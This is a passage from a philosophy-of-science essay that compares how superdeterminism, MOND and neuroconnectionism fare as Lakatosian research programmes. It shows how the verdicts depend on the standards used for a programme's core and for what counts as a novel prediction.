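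Kitajima also describes intermediate programmes in which the settings and the hidden properties are only partly correlated. Physicists can measure the correlation by mutual information, which is zero if the hidden properties reveal nothing about the settings and grows as they reveal more. In one version, the hidden information belongs to an eavesdropper who partly knows which settings people will use, a possibility that matters for the security of quantum cryptography. These programmes keep the core of superdeterminism, but their new positive heuristic gives researchers a quantity to calculate and a practical problem to solve. Kitajima thinks such a change could make the programme progressive.

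### Exchanging the standards

These verdicts depend heavily on the standards used, as applying each dispute's standard to the other shows. Duerr and Wolf deny that MOND is a programme, partly because its relativistic theories share too little. Doerig and colleagues require only a family resemblance among neuroconnectionist models, and include almost any network that researchers can use to test a hypothesis about the brain. Neuroconnectionism would have trouble qualifying as a programme by Duerr and Wolf's standard. If MOND were judged by Doerig and colleagues' standard, the failure of TeVeS would count as guidance towards RMOND, and MOND's successes with galaxies would count for the whole family.

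A broad core also makes it easier for a programme to collect successes, but harder to tell which of its claims they support. For example, the rotation of galaxies supports Milgrom's formula at low accelerations but gives little support to RMOND's account of the early universe, which has to be tested separately.

Disagreement about what counts as a new prediction has a similar effect. MOND's fourth-power law, Sperling's letters and the improved match between networks and brains can each count as a success or as something the theorists had already allowed for, depending on when people knew the facts and how they used them. Historians could answer some of these questions, for example by checking which data Milgrom relied on in 1983. Others require a choice between definitions, and someone who makes that choice only after seeing which programme it favours has not tested either programme.
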